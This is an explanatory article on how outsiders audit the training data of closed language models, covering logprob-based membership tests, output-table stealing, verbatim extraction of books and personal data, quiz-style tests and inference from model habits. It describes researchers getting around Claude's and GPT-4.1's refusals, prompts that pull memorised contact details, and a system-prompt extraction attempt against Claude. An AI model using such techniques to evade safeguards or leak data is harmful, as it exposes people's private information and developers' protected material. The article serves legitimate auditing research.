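Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested was refusing any request that combines logit bias with logprobs, since the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) later aimed to estimate a model's hidden size, number of layers and total number of weights without logit bias or a list of probabilities for the most likely tokens.

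### Could a recovered output table reveal under-trained tokens?

Training shapes the output table, so a recovered table might show which tokens were rare in the training data. But Land and Bartolo's scores don't work directly on a recovered table, because they use the lengths and directions of embeddings, which the attack doesn't preserve. The attack returns W·G, where W is the true table and G is an unknown square matrix that mixes and stretches W's columns.

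For example, a token embedding of (4, 0) is four times as long as one of (0, 1). If G divides the first number by 4 and multiplies the second by 4, the embeddings become (1, 0) and (0, 4), and the second embedding is now four times as long as the first. The outsider can't tell which version is the original. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker could, in principle, narrow G down to a rotation, which would preserve lengths and angles, but they have no efficient method for this.

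Some comparisons don't depend on G, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two embeddings are relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary. Since unused tokens have similar output embeddings, an outsider could look for tokens unusually close, by this measure, to ones known to be unused. Someone would first have to show on open models that this method finds the same tokens as Land and Bartolo's scores.

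Finlayson and colleagues point out that outsiders can also identify tokens that are never the most likely choice, whatever the prompt. A model that always picks the most likely token could not repeat such a token. Whether a token is in this group depends on where its embedding lies among the others, and membership is poor evidence that the token was rare in training.

A search for under-trained tokens is therefore possible in principle, but it has little practical value for current models. Carlini and colleagues extracted the full output tables of only two closed models, ada and babbage, which were old and small, and they deleted the data afterwards. Asking a model to repeat a suspicious token is much easier and requires no probabilities.

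*Pandora's White-Box* (2024) describes a more direct use, which is to test whether a text was in the training data. The test relies only on what this kind of attack can recover, and the researchers simulated it on Pythia, a family of open models. It has to learn from texts already labelled as in or out of the training data, and outsiders rarely have reliable labels for a closed model.

### Using outputs to identify a model

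The directions in which a model's outputs can vary are also a signature of that model. In the four-token example, an output in which the logit for "fish" isn't the sum of those for "cat" and "dog" must have come from another model. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on saved versions of a small Pythia model. An output from the version saved at training step 120,000 fitted that version's signature but not those of the versions saved just before and after it.

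An auditor who records outputs and signatures regularly can therefore detect updates that a company hasn't announced:

| Outputs for the same prompts | Signature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left the output table alone |
| Changed | Changed by a small correction | Training with LoRA, a cheap method that adds a limited adjustment to the weights |
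| Changed | Changed throughout | Further training of the whole model |

A test result about training data applies only to the model tested, so if the model's signature changes between March and June, the auditor has to run the test again. A signature can also show that a company is selling another developer's open-weight model under its own name, in which case anything known about that model's training data applies to the product too.

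A matching signature is much better evidence than a mismatch, because a company can disguise a borrowed model by training it a little further, which changes the signature. A company can also make a model look larger than it is. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small's hidden size appear to be 1,024 by adding random extra directions to its outputs.

### Scoring a text

The second use of logprobs starts from a particular text. The tester finds the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it, and combines these into a score. The oldest score is perplexity. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ:

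perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 22 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 22 equally likely tokens. Training on a text lowers the model's perplexity on it, but predictable text has low perplexity even if the model never trained on it.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues proposed an alternative called Min-K% Prob in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). It uses only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If M is the set of those tokens and |M| is their number:

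Min-K% Prob = (1/|M|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for the xᵢ in M

The idea is that a text the model has never met usually contains a few very surprising words, while training on the text makes those words less surprising. Here is a ten-word sentence with invented probabilities, in which each word is one token:

| | The | keeper | of | the | lighthouse | kept | bees | on | its | roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
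| Probability | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Logprob | −1.61 | −6.91 | −0.92 | −0.69 | −3.91 | −4.61 | −6.21 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.61 |

The logprobs sum to −31.07 and average −3.11, so the perplexity is about 22. With K set to 20, the Min-K% Prob score is the average of the two lowest logprobs, those of "keeper" and "bees", which is −6.56.

Suppose the model had trained on this sentence, and the only effect was to raise the probability of "bees" to 0.2. The perplexity falls to about 14. The two lowest logprobs are now those of "keeper" and "kept", and Min-K% Prob rises by 0.80 to −5.76. The average logprob over all ten tokens rises by only 0.46, because it includes the predictable words, which dilute the change.

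Either score needs a threshold, which the tester sets using other texts whose membership is known.

### The test of books on GPT-3

Shi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob to look for copyrighted books in the training data of text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI has since retired. To set the threshold, they took 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023, too late for the model to have trained on them. They cut 100 passages of 512 words from each book. Min-K% Prob separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for perplexity.

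They then applied the threshold to passages from 100 random books in Books3, a collection of pirated e-books. For nearly 90 of the books, the test classed more than half of the passages as part of the training data.

The result attracted attention because it seemed to show that a closed model had been trained on pirated books, but the two groups used to set the threshold differed in more than membership. The members were books famous enough for ChatGPT to have memorised them and are widely quoted online, while the non-members were new books that hardly anyone had quoted yet. The threshold may therefore partly separate well-known books from obscure ones, or older books from newer ones, and scores of this kind do little better than chance in fairer comparisons. Even if the test correctly identified a passage as training data, it could not show that OpenAI had used the Books3 copy.

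### Pooling weak signals from a whole dataset

A score that barely distinguishes members from non-members one text at a time can still reveal a difference between large groups of texts. Suppose training on a text raises its score, on average, by a tenth of the standard deviation across texts. The AUC for single texts would be only about 0.53. But the expected difference between the average scores of 2,000 members and 2,000 similar non-members would be more than three times the standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in the same direction less than once in a thousand tries. With 100 texts in each group, chance could easily explain the same difference.

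Maini, Jia and colleagues built a test on this principle in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). It is meant for someone who owns a body of writing and suspects that a developer trained on it:

1. The owner supplies the suspect texts and a set of comparable texts that the developer can't have had, such as unpublished drafts.
2. The tester calculates many membership scores for part of each set, including perplexity and Min-K% Prob, and fits a formula that gives the most weight to the scores that best separate the sets.
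3. The tester applies the formula to the remaining texts and uses a standard statistical test to decide whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

The third step uses new texts because a formula fitted to many scores will always find some difference in the texts used to fit it. On Pythia models, whose training data is public, the method detected the parts of the Pile that the models had trained on and produced no false positives. It counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, a lenient threshold that would wrongly flag about one in ten unused datasets if each were tested once.

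The method depends on the comparison texts. Pooling more texts reduces random error but not bias, so it can make a biased comparison look like evidence of training. If an author's published stories are slightly more polished than the drafts, for example, the polish might also shift the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 2,000 texts on each side, that shift would look as significant as the effect of training.

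### Which models still return logprobs

All these scores require probabilities, and the leading models of 2026 mostly don't provide them.

| Developer | Models without logprobs | Models with logprobs | Most tokens listed per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off | 20 (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | Gemini 3 models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 |
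| xAI | Grok 4.20 and newer | Older Grok models | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude models (as of 2025) | None | – |

OpenAI's programming guide *Using GPT-6* says to remove any request for logprobs unless the reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have. The guide doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5 rejected such requests with the message that reasoning models don't support logprobs, while GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned logprobs with reasoning off. Several of these models gave a server error when users asked for more than one candidate token, though GPT-5.4 later returned 20.

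Google introduced logprobs for Gemini, then removed them from newer models within about a year. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes an option to return logprobs for 1 to 20 candidate tokens. But users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* complained that the feature had disappeared from Gemini 2.5 around 24 October without an announcement. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, others reported that newer models had also lost it overnight. J_Kvt, who could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs.

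xAI's *Chat Completions* reference page states that Grok 4.20 and newer models silently ignore a request for logprobs, so a program gets an ordinary answer with no warning that the data is missing. Anthropic did not offer logprobs for Claude in the years when OpenAI and Google did.

### What the restrictions cost an auditor

The test of text-davinci-003 relied on the API's "echo" setting, which returned the user's own text. Combined with logprobs, it gave the probability of every token in a passage in a single request. OpenAI stopped allowing this combination in 2023, before the work on stealing output tables. An auditor now has to send a separate request for each token, containing the text before it, so a 500-token passage takes 500 requests.

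Even then, the auditor sees only the most likely tokens. A token outside the top 20 must have a probability below 1/21, or 4.8%, because the 20 tokens above it are at least as likely. For a list of eight, the limit is 1/9, or 11.1%. In the sentence about the lighthouse, four of the ten words fall below 4.8% and could be missing from a list of 20. Two of them are "keeper" and "bees", the only words that Min-K% Prob used. A short list can therefore omit the tokens that this score depends on, along with some of the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

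Logit bias could make those tokens visible again, but xAI's page lists it as unsupported. Without it, the complete outputs needed for the older signature method are also far harder to obtain.

Reasoning models create a different problem because they write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. The final answer depends on those steps as well as on the prompt, so even if the API returned logprobs for the answer, they would not be the probabilities in the formulas above. An auditor can avoid this by turning reasoning off where the API allows it. For OpenAI, that means testing GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT-6 Astra, and a finding about one of these models may not hold for another.

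Unstable access also makes results hard to repeat. A researcher who had scored a set of books on Gemini 3 could have suddenly lost the ability to check the scores. The probabilities can also vary while the feature works. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned one of several slightly different sets for the same request, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. This variation adds noise to tests that already depend on small differences.

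### The case for restricting logprobs

The security argument is that probabilities help competitors and attackers. Full outputs make it easier to train a cheaper imitation of a model (distillation) and to reconstruct prompts a company wants to keep hidden. They can also expose part of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm from losing the output table, but warned that others might extend the attack. These concerns explain the changes of 2024, but OpenAI, Google and xAI give no reason in their notices about the newer models, so security may be only part of the explanation.

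Finlayson and colleagues think providers should keep the feature. They argue that knowing the hidden size doesn't let a competitor copy a model, and that their method only makes distillation and prompt reconstruction cheaper, while customers gain a way to check which model they are paying for.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible compromise, in which an API lists the most likely tokens in order but leaves out their probabilities. Every model can produce only certain rankings, so a long enough list identifies it. Finding another model with the same set of possible rankings is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in general. An attacker with very long lists could still approximate the output table, but identifying a model generally takes a shorter list than stealing the table does. Customers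 could therefore detect an unannounced change to the model without the API exposing its weights. The rankings would not help determine whether a book was in the training data, because perplexity and Min-K% Prob both require the probabilities.

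## What does it prove when a model reproduces a text?

Even a closed model that returns no probabilities sometimes reproduces text that somebody else wrote. Researchers call this extraction when the text comes from the model's training data and the output matches it verbatim or nearly so. A long reproduced passage is the strongest evidence an outsider can get that a closed model trained on those words. It is much weaker evidence of where the developer got them. A failed attempt to extract a text is almost no evidence that the model didn't train on it.

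### How the chance of a coincidence falls with length

The probability that a model writes a given passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. For the sentence about the lighthouse keeper's bees, the ten invented probabilities multiply to about 3 in 100 trillion.

The probability falls faster when the text is less predictable. The figures below, also invented, are for a model that never trained on the passage, and they assume that every correct next word has the same probability.

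| Kind of text | Probability of each word | 10 words | 38 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 0.05 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10⁴⁹ | 1 in 10¹³⁰ |
| Very predictable prose | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 275 billion | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Strings of set phrases | 0.9 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Standard licence wording | 0.99 | 9 in 10 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

A common minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Short matches are unreliable partly because testers make many attempts. In a million attempts at very predictable prose, a tester should expect about a thousand accidental ten-word matches, but the chance of even one accidental 38-word match is less than 1 in 250,000.

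The bottom rows show why common phrases are poor evidence, however long they are. A model trained on many software licences can write out the usual wording of a licence that wasn't in its training data, and it can list countries alphabetically without copying a list. Random strings are good evidence because general patterns in language don't help a model predict them. For example, a typical 36-character random identifier, of the kind software uses to label records, is one of about 5 × 10³⁶ possibilities.

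Words in the prompt don't count as reproduced, and the more of a passage the prompt contains, the easier the rest is to guess. The tester also has to turn off web search, since a model that can open a page can copy from it.

A long match between a model's output and a public-domain novel such as *Frankenstein* is good evidence that the model trained on those words. But it doesn't show that the developer needed permission to use them, and the novel has too many copies online for the match to help identify a dataset.

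### Checking ChatGPT's output against the web

An outsider needs something to compare a closed model's output with to recognise training data in it. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) combined four public collections of training text, including the Pile, into a searchable collection of nine terabytes. They counted an output as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this collection. To choose this threshold, they looked for overlaps in news articles written after a large public training dataset was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. They also discarded repetitive strings, such as runs of spaces and lists of numbers.

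They first tested the approach on open models with public training data. Of the billion tokens each model generated, between 0.16% and 1.44% belonged to passages copied from that data.

ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) at first seemed to copy far less. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to a match. But with prompts designed to bring out memorised text, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different strings for about $200. These included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, the abstract of a *Nature* paper, people's contact details and a Bitcoin address. The longest was a website's terms of service, at over 4,000 characters. A later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reported recovering thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

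The automatic check misses many reproduced texts. When the 2023 team searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 on the web, but only 70 were in the nine-terabyte collection. The check could also count a text as reproduced when it wasn't, because the 25-token limit came from news articles, and contracts or software licences by different writers may well share longer runs.

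### Whole books from production models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked for much longer matches. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. They gave each model part of a book's opening, typically from the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply reproduced at least 60% of the withheld part of the opening in one unbroken run, they kept asking the model to continue without giving it any more of the book's text. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards.

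A model that reproduces a novel makes small slips, so the researchers needed a score that tolerates a wrong word but ignores chance resemblances:

1. Find the runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard any shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if no more than ten words separate them, then discard any shorter than 100 words.
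4. Add up the matching words that are left and divide by the length of the book.

Suppose a model gets 60 words right, changes one, gets 30 right, replaces six words with six others, and then gets 45 right. Step 2 joins the first two runs into one of 90 words, and step 3 adds the last run, so the passage counts as 135 matching words. If the last run had been only eight words, step 2 would have discarded it, and the passage would have scored zero because the remaining 90 words fall short of the 100-word minimum. The method therefore misses some real copying to avoid counting accidental matches.

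These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest near-verbatim run | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs recovered no more than 10% of a book, but even Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

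GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote pages with the right characters in the right scene. The researchers did not count such text as reproduction, and it would be weak evidence that the model trained on the book, because a model could learn the plot from summaries and reviews.

The researchers used different settings for each model and tuned some of those settings to recover more text, so the table doesn't rank the models, and they don't claim that Claude memorises more than the others. They also chose most of the books because an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised them heavily, so the results can't show how much of an ordinary book these models would reproduce.

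As a control, the researchers used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and every model failed to continue its opening. This is the right kind of control, but one book can't establish a false positive rate. All four models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that had been in a pirated collection since 2020, so the test gave the same result for an unseen book and an available but less famous one. The length of the matches is a better reason to trust the positive findings, because no novel is plausibly predictable enough for a model to write 6,000 words of it by accident.

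### Which copy did the model learn from?

Ahmed and colleagues took their reference texts from Books3, the pirated collection that Shi and colleagues had used to test GPT-3. As with any reproduced page, a close match doesn't show which copy of the book the model was trained on. The scoring method also ignores small differences, such as a misprint or a British spelling, that might distinguish one edition from another.

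The amount of text a model reproduces rules out some explanations. Scattered quotations are unlikely to supply 95.8% of a novel in the right order, so Claude's training data almost certainly contained something close to a full copy. GPT-4.1's main run on *Harry Potter* stopped at the end of chapter one, which on its own would also fit a model that had seen only a free sample chapter. Except for the four books that Claude reproduced almost whole, Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim only that the reproduced text was in the training data.

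The ChatGPT study had the same difficulty with entire datasets. Nearly all the matches in RedPajama, one of its four collections, were also in at least one of the others. A match shows that the words were in circulation. When several collections contain the same page, a match can't show which of them OpenAI used, or whether OpenAI used any of them.

If a model reproduces a phrase that was planted in only one copy of a text, the phrase could identify that copy as the source. Even when the source is unknown, reproduction can matter legally, because a German court has ruled that memorised text can itself be an infringing copy.

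### Filling in a missing name

Models don't reproduce most books at length, so researchers have devised tests that need only a word or a choice from the model. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used one called name cloze in *Speak, Memory*. They drew 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Every passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name and no other names. They hid the name and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to supply it.

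The passages contain almost no clues to the character's name. One of the researchers got none right without looking anything up, and always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 correctly named the character in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first *Harry Potter* and 57% from *1984*.

The researchers also ran the test on BERT, an older model with known training sources. BERT scored almost zero on nearly every book but got 13% for *Fifty Shades of Grey*. They then found the novel in BookCorpus, one of the collections BERT was trained on. In this case, at least, an unusually high score correctly indicated that a book was in the training data.

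The main confound is fame. GPT-4 averaged 24% on novels published before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% on bestsellers and about 2% on novels by Black authors and on English-language fiction from outside the US and Britain. The researchers searched the web for ten-word strings from each book. Strings from *Harry Potter* returned an average of 3,074 results. The rank correlation between Google hits and GPT-4's scores was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. *OWL* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with high scores for famous titles such as *Of Mice and Men* and scores near zero for less prominent works.

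A famous book can therefore score well because the model was trained on quotations from it, even if the developer never had the whole text. The model may also answer some passages correctly without having memorised them. If it recognises the setting of *Alice*, it can answer "Alice", which is likely to be right in most passages where a single name appears. A high score is good evidence that a model has learned material from a book, but it doesn't show whether the training data contained a complete copy or many fragments.

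### Picking out the real passage

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) turns the problem into a multiple-choice quiz. Each question contains a real passage and three paraphrases written by another model, and the model under test has to pick the original. Because models tend to favour certain answer positions, *DE-COP* asks each question in all 24 possible orders. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

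The researchers used 165 books, comparing older ones that developers might have trained on with books published in 2023 or later. On the older books, ChatGPT picked the original passage 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 picked it 73% of the time. Given 32 tokens of a passage and asked for the rest, ChatGPT produced a close match only 1.4% of the time and Claude 2.1 only 8%. The quiz can therefore detect a model's familiarity with a text even when the model can't reproduce it.

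A model may recognise human writing by its style even if it hasn't seen the book, so an accuracy of 72% doesn't mean that the test correctly identified 72% of the books. The result has to be compared with the model's accuracy on books it can't have seen. For open models and GPT-3, where the researchers could use token probabilities, that comparison gave an average AUC of 0.92.

As in the test by Shi and colleagues, the two groups of books also differed in fame and age. The researchers had added many bestsellers to the older group and acknowledge that quotations online may have raised the models' scores. To check whether the older passages were easier, they gave the quiz to ten people, who got 34% right overall and did better on the new books. This is evidence against the older paraphrases being worse, but it doesn't remove the effect of online quotations. Claude 2.1's AUC also depended on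 which model wrote the paraphrases, at 0.948 with Claude 2.0 and 0.884 with ChatGPT.

### The paywalled O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used the same quiz to test whether OpenAI had trained on text that readers normally pay for. The researchers used 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media. The publisher gives away chapters one and four of each book and the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter, and charges for the rest. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, is the company's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

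For GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023, the researchers compared 19 books from before 2023 with five from 2024. On the paywalled text, the AUC was 0.82, which means that the older book had the higher score in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of an older and a newer book. When the researchers shuffled the "older" and "newer" labels at random, they got an AUC at least that high only 1.4% of the time. The AUC was close to 0.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

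This is moderate evidence that GPT-4o had seen paywalled text from some of the older books. But the study had only five newer books for comparison, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96. Two of those five were also poor controls because O'Reilly had put draft chapters online before the cutoff, which leaves only three clean comparison books. If GPT-4o trained on the drafts, the true difference is larger than the study found.

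Even on the newer books, GPT-4o picked the real passage 78% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o mini and 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o's score is higher than the 72% that ChatGPT scored on suspect books in the original DE-COP study, although the two studies used different books and paraphrases. More capable models are better at telling human writing from a paraphrase, so a high score alone is increasingly weak evidence of training. There is also less room for training to raise a score that is already high.

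Rosenblat and colleagues argue that a general change in writing style over time can't explain the result, because GPT-4o mini has the same cutoff and showed no such pattern. This supports their argument, but a smaller model might also be worse at detecting such a change. In a stronger check, they repeated the quiz on a smaller sample with paraphrases from two unrelated models. The AUC was 0.85 and 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the original paraphrases on the same sample.

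The comparison between free and paywalled text is less convincing evidence that OpenAI relied on copies from behind the paywall. GPT-4o's AUC was only 0.64 on the free text, but that text comes mostly from the openings of chapters, which read differently from the middle. When the researchers compared the last free passage of each chapter with the first paywalled one, the AUC was 0.80 for the free passages and 0.74 for the paywalled ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

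A model's recognition of paywalled text also does not show that OpenAI got past O'Reilly's paywall. All the books were in LibGen, a pirate library where anyone could download them. Excerpts could also have reached OpenAI through quotations on other sites or users who pasted them into ChatGPT.

### Guessing surprising words

Name cloze works only for passages that contain names. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, extended the idea to any word that is hard to guess. They used BERT, a small model that memorises little, to find words that seemed improbable in context. One example is "hexagon", in a sentence telling someone they are so far from the speaker's inner circle that they are basically a hexagon. They hid these words one at a time and counted a passage as memorised if the target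 model guessed at least two correctly.

The test was run on 8,000 excerpts, about half from well-known books and half from books published in 2023. For GPT-4, the best version of the test correctly flagged 64% of the excerpts from well-known books. Of all the excerpts it flagged, 83% were from those books. This implies that it also flagged about 13% of the excerpts from the 2023 books, which GPT-4 can't have trained on. For GPT-3.5, the test flagged only about one in nine of the excerpts from well-known books.

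The researchers then tested 100 articles that the *New York Times* listed in its lawsuit against OpenAI, with 100 CNN articles from 2023 as a comparison. For GPT-4, the test flagged 44 of the *Times* articles and 24 of the CNN articles. After the researchers removed words that small models could guess, the numbers fell to 14 and 6. For GPT-3.5, this stricter version flagged three *Times* articles and five CNN articles, so it failed to distinguish the *Times* articles from the comparison set.

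The old and new books again differ in fame and age, and the news articles come from different outlets and years. One experiment avoided this problem by training GPT-3.5 further on a set of science questions released after the model's cutoff. The share of hidden words it guessed correctly rose from 17% to 90%. The method clearly responds to training, at least when the training is recent and concentrated on a small dataset.

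### When a model can't reproduce a text

Models memorise only a small part of their training data. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier work in which many models could reproduce roughly 1% of it when given the preceding 50 or so tokens. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a passage was in the training data, and the model fails to continue it. The model had about a 99% chance of failing even if it was trained on the passage, so the probability that the passage was in the data falls only from 50% to about 49.7%.

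Testing more passages from the same book adds less evidence than independent tests would, because memorisation depends heavily on how often a text appears in the training data. A model that trained once on an obscure book may have memorised none of it. Suppose instead that training on the book gave the model an independent 1% chance of reproducing each of 100 passages. Failure on all of them would then lower the probability that the model had trained on the book from 50% to about 27%.

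A closed model may also fail to reproduce text that it has memorised. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest strings they had recovered from gpt-3.5-turbo and prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already produced every one in full. A related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had not turned into a chatbot, completed 75%. This suggests that both models had memorised the strings in pretraining and that later training made the chatbot less likely to reproduce them.

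Results can also change after a company updates its system. By May 2024, Ravichander and colleagues could no longer get exact copies of the articles in the *Times* lawsuit, and they suspect that further training or an output filter is the reason. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue any book it had started, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text by starting again with the first sentence of each chapter.

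## What do a model's habits, mistakes and blind spots reveal?

Most of what a model writes doesn't match any known text, but its habits, skills and gaps in knowledge also come from training. Outsiders use these traits to guess what data a closed model was trained on. In a few cases, the developer later confirmed the guess or gave a different explanation.

### The Claude character document

In late 2025, Richard Weiss tried to get Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a company places before a user's conversation. Some replies included a section called "soul_overview". Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss eventually recovered a text of about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

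Weiss had no original to compare the text with, so he regenerated one reply ten times. The only difference was a missing parenthetical. A model that makes up a long text usually words it differently each time, so this was good evidence of a fixed document. The evidence would be much weaker if the software had always picked the most likely token, because then even an invented text would come out the same.

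The repetition could not show whether the text came from training or from a hidden prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples of the text it should produce. She said that the recovered versions were not always completely accurate but that most were faithful to the original.

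Anthropic published a full "constitution" for Claude in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the document at more than 35,000 tokens, two and a half times as long as the recovered text. Anthropic was still revising the document when Askell confirmed it, so differences between the two versions don't show that Claude made mistakes.

Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to write synthetic training data, such as conversations in which the constitution might be relevant and rankings of possible responses. If Anthropic used the earlier document in the same way, Claude would have been trained on its contents many times in different forms, which may be why Claude could recite so much of the document.

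### Why GPT models mentioned goblins

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often with GPT-5.1. After the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Someone who saw only the outputs might have guessed that OpenAI had added fantasy novels or gaming forums to the pretraining data.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a different explanation. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. OpenAI compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the answers that mentioned them.

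The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused model-written answers as training examples. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

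An outsider could have discovered part of this by asking the same questions under each personality and counting the mentions of goblins. Finding the cause required the scores and training data, which only OpenAI had.

### Chess

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023, and users soon noticed that it was good at chess. Carlini (2023) wrote in *Playing chess with large language models* that until then, a machine-learning model had to be designed specifically for games to play them well. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy* put the OpenAI model's strength at 1800 Elo, the rating of a strong club player.

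OpenAI researchers published a likely explanation three months later. An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves, but only those with players rated 1800 or higher.

This confirms the source of chess data for GPT-4 but not for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The LessWrong commenter only guessed that the older model learned from a similar collection. The guess is reasonable because chess games are common on the web, where every large developer collects text. But Willison (2024) observed in November that no model from outside OpenAI had shown any skill at chess. If ordinary web pages were enough, other companies' models should have played well too.

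Nobody could have worked out OpenAI's filter from the model's rating, even though both figures are 1800. A model trained on games by players rated 1800 and above can play worse than all of them, because it also learns their mistakes and may lose track of the board.

Poor play is even harder to interpret. Willison describes experiments in which most models played badly, but showing a model three examples of valid moves and the expected answers greatly improved its play. A model can therefore have learned a lot about chess and still play badly when given a simple prompt.

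### Recognising a writer

Newer models can often name the author of an anonymous text, which is evidence about whose writing they trained on. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this without giving the models web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 69% of comments from Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

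Claude Opus 5.5 was better at identifying writers it was more familiar with. It correctly attributed 92% of stories by writers it rated very familiar, 20% of those by writers it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. It also failed on every Reddit account with no earlier activity in the same forum.

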